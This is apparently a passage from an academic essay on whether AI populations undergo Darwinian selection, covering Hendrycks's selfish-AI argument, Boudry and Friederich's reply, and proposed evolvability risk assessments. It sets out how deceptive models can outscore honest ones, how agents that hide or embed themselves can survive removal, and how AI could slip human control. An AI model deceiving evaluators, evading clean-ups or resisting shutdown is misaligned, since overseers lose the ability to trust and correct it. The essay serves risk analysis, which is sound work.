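Boudry and Friederich come closest to defending this argument in their reply to Hendrycks. They draw the slightly weaker conclusion that nobody has yet made a compelling evolutionary case for expecting selfish AI.

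### Hendrycks's inference to selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on the claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development.

He supports the first claim with examples from nature. Male lions often kill the cubs of other males because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon become rare, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

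Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps something propagate, often at the expense of others, whether or not that thing intends this. He says an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. It even counts AI systems as selfish for helping people develop more intelligent successors, if those successors happen to be harder to understand.

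The second claim depends on competition. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy them. Agents that acquire resources or make themselves hard to switch off would have similar advantages. As AI systems do more of the design of their successors, they could make thousands of modifications an hour, and the original designers' intentions would soon matter little.

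He thinks competition has already made AI less safe in some respects. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks have largely replaced such programs because they perform better, although their developers understand them less well. This is reasonable evidence that competition can favour a design with a worrying property, but not that it produces a drive for power, since engineers adopted neural networks for their performance and the opacity was a side effect.

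### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection". He begins with the minimal sense, which includes selection by human breeders, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the traits it favours depend crucially on whether it is blind.

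The main comparison is with dogs, many of which are meek and obedient because breeders have kept aggressive animals from reproducing. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so the result depends on what the breeders want.

Large leaps in design and tangled lines of descent make AI development less Darwinian, but Boudry and Friederich consider human foresight more important. It influences both which variants engineers create and which ones people keep. Boudry and Friederich give more weight to the choice of what to keep, since people could select for their own purposes even if all the variants were random.

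"Is AI a Darwinian Population?" argues that competition between companies doesn't make selection blind and can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who don't want to die in a crash, and regulators punish carelessness. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades.

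Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in many more ways, and engineers understand less about how it works. They also note that an AI weapon bred to be as lethal as possible would be "domesticated" in their sense without being safe. And they accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if those systems reproduced without human supervision and competed for many generations.

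### Blind selection and marginal cases

The second step of the reassuring argument treats two different questions as one. Blindness isn't among the scales that Godfrey-Smith uses to identify paradigm cases. It is closer to the axes that Dennett used for culture, which measure foresight and top-down control. The scales indicate how much selection can build, while the presence or absence of foresight influences what it builds. A population can therefore be in any of four positions:

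| | People select for a purpose | Nobody selects for a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the paradigm case | Avida, when researchers reward programs for logical operations | Tierra, where programs compete for memory and processor time |
| Marginal | Customers choosing among companies' AI models | Texts that spread a chatbot's persona, if users share them without much thought |

Large leaps and tangled lineages mostly concern the rows of the table, and foresighted selection concerns the columns. If developers began to improve AI in small steps within separate lineages, selection could build more, but it would not favor selfish traits more strongly as long as people still chose what to keep. If people lost control of that choice, the results could still be harmful even if AI changed in large leaps.

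In Harris's model, deception can evolve alongside capability even though designs change in large leaps and humans control computing power. Leaps in design and human selection are therefore not enough to prevent harmful traits from accumulating. The result depends on some programs producing perfect copies of themselves, so it doesn't show that such traits can accumulate without reliable heredity.

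Harris also found that a population's high average fitness can hide a growing danger if there is no limit to how much harm a program can do. Suppose the population stays the same size and harmful programs become ten times rarer each generation, but each one does a hundred times more harm. The total harm would grow tenfold per generation, even though almost every program was harmless.

Boudry and Friederich discuss the related objection that a selfish AI might pretend to be docile because it understands how people are selecting it. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. For the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

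This answers a claim about hidden motives, but deception can raise a model's score even without them. Suppose two models each complete 80 out of 100 tasks. One reports its 20 failures and the other claims to have completed all 100. Evaluators give a point for each task they believe was successful, and they catch half of the false claims. The honest model gets 80 points and the other gets 90. To remove the advantage, the evaluators would have to deduct at least one point for each false claim they catch. If they caught only one in ten, they would have to deduct at least nine. With a smaller deduction, they would favour a trait they didn't want, even though people with foresight would be doing all the selecting.

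Foresight also does not safeguard human interests if AI systems, rather than humans, do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that even AI systems that redesigned themselves would not undergo blind selection, because they would plan the changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* similarly distinguishes selection among existing variants from "agent-directed evolution", in which agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. But an AI system that chose its successors for loyalty to itself would also be selecting with foresight, and its choices may not serve human interests.

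### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the discussion in April 2026 with a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem, though a safely enclosed one.

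Boudry considers this essentially the same distinction that he and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree mainly about how much protection the breeder scenario offers and how close AI is to leaving it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that human control is weaker than the word "breeder" suggests. When a model's weights are public, many people can copy and modify it, and no central authority controls which versions spread. Selection also happens at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, but a social media platform may then select versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select versions that are good at attacking computers. Finally, people will select AI for greater cognitive ability, which will narrow the gap in ability that helps humans stay in control.

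Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary condensed from a longer essay. A version of that essay appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues that selection by many breeders is still breeding. A platform company that selects for engagement gets the trait it wants, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. He adds that people with different aims will select for different traits, which makes AI as a whole less likely to converge on one selfish type.

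He is probably right that this selection isn't blind, but a harmful trait can spread either way. Having many selectors makes it less likely that all of them will favour the same dangerous trait, but more likely that at least one will. If each of 1,000 independent developers had a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous system, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would produce one.

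Boudry points out that chess programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. This shows that cognitive skill in one domain doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a poor guide to agents that can write software and use the internet.

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that developers of complex AI will have to judge it by its "phenotype", its observable behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If people then use it ten million times, it would fail this way about 100 times on average.

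They also appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that, when society could collapse, regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow a transition from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

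In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged by visible traits and, for most of history, knew nothing about genetics. He also thinks that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether an AI system would have goals of its own.

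The history of breeding doesn't refute the point about rare failures. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, and a company can distribute a faulty model much faster than farmers can plant a new potato. The argument for precaution is about what to do while people disagree over whether an ecosystem scenario is close, and it doesn't show that one is.

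The practical disagreement is smaller than it might seem from the exchange, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He even thinks some AI will probably escape human control eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. He expects a long contest between such systems and their pursuers, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of humanity.

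### Spreading traits that training has already produced

The reassuring argument is about traits that selection would have to build. But if training has already produced a harmful trait, selection only has to make it common. Distribution explanations describe this kind of change, which can happen even in a marginal population.

Suppose a tenth of all models flatter their users, and flattering models leave 20% more derivatives than the others. If derivatives always resemble their parents in this respect, flattering models will make up about 41% of the population after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. This doesn't require any new trait to arise, and it could happen even if designers were making large changes to everything else, as long as derivatives still inherited the tendency to flatter.

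Selection can also act on survival, without reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that reproductive output is only one proxy for fitness, because survival also affects the make-up of future populations. Hendrycks's example of a system that is inconvenient to switch off fits this well. Suppose half of a company's AI systems are easy to remove and half are deeply embedded in its operations. If the company removes 30% of the easily removed systems and 10% of the embedded ones each year, about 78% of the systems left after five years will be embedded.

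Efforts to eliminate dangerous AI could have a similar effect. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's comparison with antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria when they don't kill the whole population. Suppose one in 1,000 self-copying agents is good at hiding, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary agents but only half of the hidden ones. Hidden agents would then make up about 5% of the survivors after one clean-up and 71% after two. The clean-ups would still be worthwhile because far fewer agents would remain, but those agents would be harder to find.

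Boudry doubts that training has produced anything that deserves to be called deception. He thinks language models write deceptive text because they are good at continuing stories, and their training data contain many stories about deceit. In biology, a deceiver gains something from the deception, and so its genes become more common. He says a language model in use has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

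This last claim seems too strong. A single conversation usually has no effect on how often people copy a model, but millions together can. If a company releases whichever candidate its users rate most highly, and misleading answers get higher ratings, the weights that produce those answers will spread. This is compatible with Drexler's description, because the parameters that selection acts on are those same weights. It holds whether the deception is genuine or only apparent, since users respond to what the model writes.

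Boudry's better reply is that developers select against such behaviour when they discover it. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, and says that newer models do better on alignment tests. In the example of flattering models, flattery would become rarer despite its 20% advantage if developers removed it from more than one in six of the derivatives that would otherwise have inherited it. But developers can only correct behaviour they notice, and alignment tests have the same difficulty with rare failures as other tests of behaviour.

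A distribution explanation could account for mild flattery becoming common, but not for how an AI system acquired a coordinated set of drives for survival, reproduction and power. If only selection could produce such drives, finding that AI is marginally Darwinian would be good evidence that AI systems lack them. However, training and selection can alternate. Developers may choose a slightly flattering model, train the next model partly on its answers, and choose again. Training would then produce the stronger versions of the trait that selection would otherwise have had to build.

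### Which population is marginal?

The third step of the argument, that AI development is far from the paradigm case, can be true of some AI populations and false of others. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. This is clearly correct, but it concerns successive models from one company, not the prompts, tools and programs that people use with those models.

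In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection among agents' code was far more cumulative than selection among released models, although the underlying model's weights never changed. Humans still controlled selection, because researchers chose the tests.

Selection could be blinder for texts that spread between people and chatbots than for the models themselves. Boudry and Friederich say that cultural selection is relatively blind when people copy ideas without much reflection, and they give superstitions, addictions and fads as examples of memes that can work against human interests. By that standard, a text that led lonely users to share it could be under fairly blind selection, even if the company that made the chatbot had selected its model with great care. The evidence that such texts evolve is still weak, so this is only a possible exception.

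### Dangers that do not come from selection

Even if all the premises were true, they would remove only one reason to expect dangerous AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this and set aside another well-known argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from surviving and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers. If that reasoning is sound, AI could be dangerous without any evolutionary history.

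Boudry thinks instrumental convergence is a weak argument too. In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes the enduring drives of evolved creatures from the "goals" of AI systems, which he regards as narrow and dependent on context. He may be right, but a low score on Godfrey-Smith's scales doesn't support this claim about how AI systems work. Someone could agree that AI is only marginally Darwinian and still expect training to produce agents that pursue long-term goals.

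Other dangers don't require AI systems to want anything. *Instrumental succession* warns against assuming that AI will behave like an organism, since AI was engineered and did not evolve to reproduce. But the paper is still about a gradual transfer of agency from people to AI. Hendrycks describes how competition could encourage such a transfer in wartime. Leaders who believe they will certainly lose unless they give their weapons more autonomy may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. This could happen once, with a single model that has no descendants.

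The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused harm without selection. Correctly judging that the agents involved were not a Darwinian population would not have prevented it.

A marginal verdict is therefore more reassuring to people who attributed more of the risk to selection. Suppose someone saw a 10% chance of disaster from evolved selfishness and an independent 10% chance from other causes, or 19% overall. Learning that selection could not produce selfish AI would reduce the total to 10%. Someone who had attributed nearly all the danger to training errors, misuse or reckless competition would have almost no reason to change their estimate.

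## Changes that would bring AI closer to the paradigm case

Most of what keeps AI populations marginal comes from how developers build and run them, so it could change. To see what changes would do, suppose a company runs 1,000 bookkeeping agents on one language model. Each month it shuts them all down and starts 1,000 new ones from three official releases, in whatever proportions its contracts require. Some agents do better work than others, but the company doesn't start more agents like them as a result, and nothing an agent learns carries over to the next month.

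### Memory that successors inherit

The company first makes each new agent the successor of one old agent, which it picks at random. The successor receives its predecessor's instructions, tools and memory. The agents now have parents, and H rises because what they learn can be passed on.

Some agents already build memories of this kind. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a self-modifying system that created a file for its findings without being told to. It then used its notes about a success in generation 55 and a failure in generation 66 when making changes in generation 67.

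Even if a file lasts, each successor must pass on its contents accurately. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies simulated societies of language-model agents, points out that cumulative culture needs accurate transmission as well as durable records and new ideas. If an improvement survives 99% of handovers between the bookkeeping agents, harmful contents will last just as well. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one user's private data, or a false memory planted by an attacker, could reach later generations.

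### Many variants in place of a few releases

With only three versions, selection would change the population little once the best had spread. So the company lets a program make a random edit to the instructions or code of one successor in ten, which produces 100 new variants a month and raises V.

By itself, this makes the agents worse. The company still picks parents at random, so a helpful edit has only a one in 1,000 chance of being in the lineage that eventually takes over. Harmful edits have the same chance and are far more common.

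In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 roughly doubles it.

### Budgets that agents earn or lose

Next, the company makes each agent pay for its computation out of what it earns. An agent that runs out of money loses its place to a profitable agent's successor. There are still only 1,000 places, so α rises. S rises too, provided earnings reflect the quality of an agent's work.

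*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the condition for an agent to support itself as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is its expected revenue and C_op is what it spends on models, tools, cloud services, transaction fees and failed attempts. Meeting this condition lets an agent persist, but it has offspring only if the surplus pays for successors.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave budgets to a population of twenty agents, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. The agents did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and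 had a model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a replacement. The agents never learned the rules or how well they were doing.

In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, where wrong answers had no penalty, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell to 10%. One of the evolved prompts began "You are a silent calculator". Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, so selection for brevity also reduced accuracy.

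This is good evidence that budgets can make success depend on inherited traits. It is weaker evidence about cumulative selection, because the lines of descent were short. The market with fines replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 19 over the whole run, fewer than the 20 it started with.

S was also unusually high in this experiment, because every agent faced the same problem in each round and every replacement started with the same balance. Outside the laboratory, one agent might get a rich customer by chance and leave the money to its successors. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents had energy budgets, and running out counted as death. But people created the agents' accounts, repaired their failures and made changes the agents requested, so an agent's survival could depend partly on its helpers.

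Suppose earnings do reflect the bookkeeping agents' work, and that one random edit in 1,000 gives an agent 10% more successors. A helpful variant will appear about once every ten months. Most such variants disappear by bad luck while they are still rare. With an advantage of 10% and handovers that succeed 99% of the time, about 16% will escape this fate. The number of improvements that take hold each month is then

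1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.16 = 0.016

or about one every five years. That is very slow, but it is the step at which cumulative selection becomes possible, since a later improvement can now arise among agents that selection has already made common. Without inherited memory the improvements would vanish, without variants they would never appear, and without budgets they would not spread.

### Edits that usually work

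The company now replaces the random editor with a language model that makes small, sensible changes. This raises C, because far more of the designs one edit away from a working agent also work. If one edit in 20 helps instead of one in 1,000, the calculation gives 0.8 improvements a month, or nine to ten a year.

Language models differ a lot in how well they edit solutions in an evolutionary search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, used 15 models as editors on eight tasks, such as planning routes and improving prompts. In these searches, the best editors made frequent small improvements rather than occasional leaps, and stayed close to solutions that already worked. How often a model beat the previous best solution explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability to do the task unaided. The novelty of its proposals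 explained almost none.

But an editor that raises C can lower V. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Replacing random parts of the programs did not have this effect. The bookkeeping company's five helpful edits a month might therefore be nearly identical.

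### New agents from a short specification

Finally, the agents start their own successors. (Some agents have already copied themselves in laboratory tests.) Each agent writes a 200-line specification, and a model uses it to build the new agent's tools and instructions. Passing through this short specification raises B, because a change to one line can reorganize the whole agent.

A tighter bottleneck conflicts with the company's first change, a memory that grows with every generation. A successor that receives only a specification loses whatever its predecessor learned but did not write into the specification. Rebuilding may also be unreliable. If the new agent has a given improvement only 90% of the time, a 10% advantage is no longer enough to preserve it, because 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. The bottleneck could then undo the cumulative selection that the earlier changes made possible.

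If the building process is reliable and agents write their main lessons into the specification, the population comes close to the paradigm case. It would be much like Tierra, except that its members could already do useful work and edit themselves intelligently. Cumulative selection was already possible before this last change, when the company still did all the copying.

### Sharing and redesign

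Once improvements take hold nine or ten times a year, dozens will be spreading at the same time in different lineages, because an improvement with a 10% advantage needs five years or more to reach half of the agents. If the lineages stay separate, most of these improvements will displace one another, since two of them can end up in the same agent only if both arise in one line of descent.

Agents can avoid this by sharing. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Group-Evolving Agents*. In their system, two parents pool their code changes and the records of their successes and failures, and each of two offspring draws on the whole pool. They compared it with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced about as many agents but without sharing. The best agent with sharing solved 71.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and combined eight of the nine most useful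 tools that had appeared. The best agent without sharing solved 56.7% and combined five, because the other four had arisen in separate branches and never reached it.

Sharing thus gives each lineage more useful variation, but it makes descent harder to trace. The best agent had 17 ancestors with sharing and nine without. Sharing also makes the tools better Darwinian individuals and the agents worse ones, because a tool can spread even if the agent that invented it was mediocre, so an agent's own performance has less influence on which traits last.

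According to the announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one reason to expect AI to evolve very fast is that it can be improved by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. But redesign can also reduce how much selection explains. The more an editor changes at once, the less a successor resembles its parent. If the company's language model rewrote half of each agent's tools every month without regard to how well they worked, an earlier improvement would survive only half the time, and no realistic advantage could preserve it. If the model instead kept the tools that worked well, the agents would go on improving, but mainly because of the model's choices rather than selection among the agents.

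### Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment

Regulators would need some way to notice such changes. In July 2026 Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment", which examines an AI model together with its surrounding software for five properties:

1. It can replicate or create new instances autonomously.
2. Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a heritable form.
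3. It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools or modifying itself.
4. It faces selection pressure from rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, the market, survival or evasion.
5. It can act on its environment through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Release would depend on explicit limits. Agents could not acquire cloud resources autonomously or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would need a signature, a means of revoking it and a closed environment to run in. Developers would log risky tool calls independently and test in advance whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

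Persistence is relevant to H, and sources of variation are relevant to V. Selection pressure is relevant to S and α, but the assessment does not cover whether success depends on an agent's own traits or whether one agent's gain is another's loss. Access to the environment does not correspond to any of Godfrey-Smith's scales, but it is still worth assessing because it affects how much harm an evolving system could do.

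The assessment's main gap is that it does not measure C. When the bookkeeping company replaced its random editor with a language model, improvement became 50 times faster, but none of the assessment's five answers would have changed. It does not measure B either. Replication matters less than its place on the list suggests, because cumulative selection began before the agents could start their own successors. Rana and Singh do not say how many of the five properties a system must have before controls apply, and in this case a regulator who waited for all five would act too late.

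Biologists have measured evolvability more directly. *Innovation in viruses* generates ten million offspring from each genome, then multiplies the share that are fitter than their parent by their average gain in fitness. By that measure, changing the editor raised the bookkeeping agents' evolvability from 0.001 × 10% = 0.01% to 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%. But the measure ignores offspring that are less fit than their parent, so an editor that breaks most agents could score as well as one that breaks hardly any. For this reason, Palmer and Feldman prefer to estimate the probability that a lineage will avoid extinction for a given number of generations (*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, 2012). That requires running the same population many times, which is expensive for AI agents. Weng and colleagues estimate that one full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000.

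Rana and Singh's checklist is much cheaper and easier to enforce. It seems best suited to deciding which systems deserve closer measurement.

### Data that would show movement

Lineage records could supply much of that measurement if they also included each variant's performance and number of descendants, which are not on Rana and Singh's list. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a system that already records each new program's parent, its generation, the type of edit, the instruction behind it and the actual change. The system also keeps failed and rejected edits, which are essential because a record of survivors alone cannot show whether their traits helped them survive.

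| Scale | What to measure | Sign of movement towards the paradigm case |
|---|---|---|
| H | Correlation between parents' and successors' traits, among agents that use the same model | Successors resemble their parents much more than they resemble unrelated agents |
| V | Number of working variants, not counting returns to an earlier form | New forms keep appearing |
| S | Correlation between a trait and number of descendants, when researchers assign customers and budgets at random | The trait still predicts success |
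| α | Other variants' descendants after researchers remove a successful variant | The others quickly fill its place |
| C | Change in performance for edits of different sizes | Small edits have small effects, and some of them help |
| B | Size of what a successor receives, compared with the finished agent | The starting material is small, and changes to it affect the whole agent |

The comparison with agents that use the same model matters because these agents will resemble one another even if they are unrelated. The correlation between traits and descendants also needs a control. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their market in which the program chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this could have been chance, but the model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to add instructions to work more carefully. If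 so, some of the improvement in the market with fines came from attraction rather than selection. The fall to 10% in the other market is stronger evidence of selection because it went against any such tendency. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control runs.

With lineage records, researchers could use the Price equation to separate selection from changes between parents and successors, such as intelligent edits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation similarly to track traits that nobody targeted in language model training. The method would be useful in a market like the one that charged for tokens, where the most important change was in a trait that had no price.

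The records should also cover several generations, to show whether early success lasts. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, in describing the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to its descendants' progress.

Even high correlations would not prove that selection was producing anything new, since exact copies of popular files would also produce them. Better evidence would be a line of descent in which one improvement spread by selection, the next arose among the agents that had it, and so on through several improvements. Researchers could then remove the improvements one at a time to check that the later ones depended on the earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine has produced something close to this in a laboratory. Finding it among agents that many companies copy and modify would be a much clearer sign that AI was moving toward the paradigm case than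 any increase in the number of agents.
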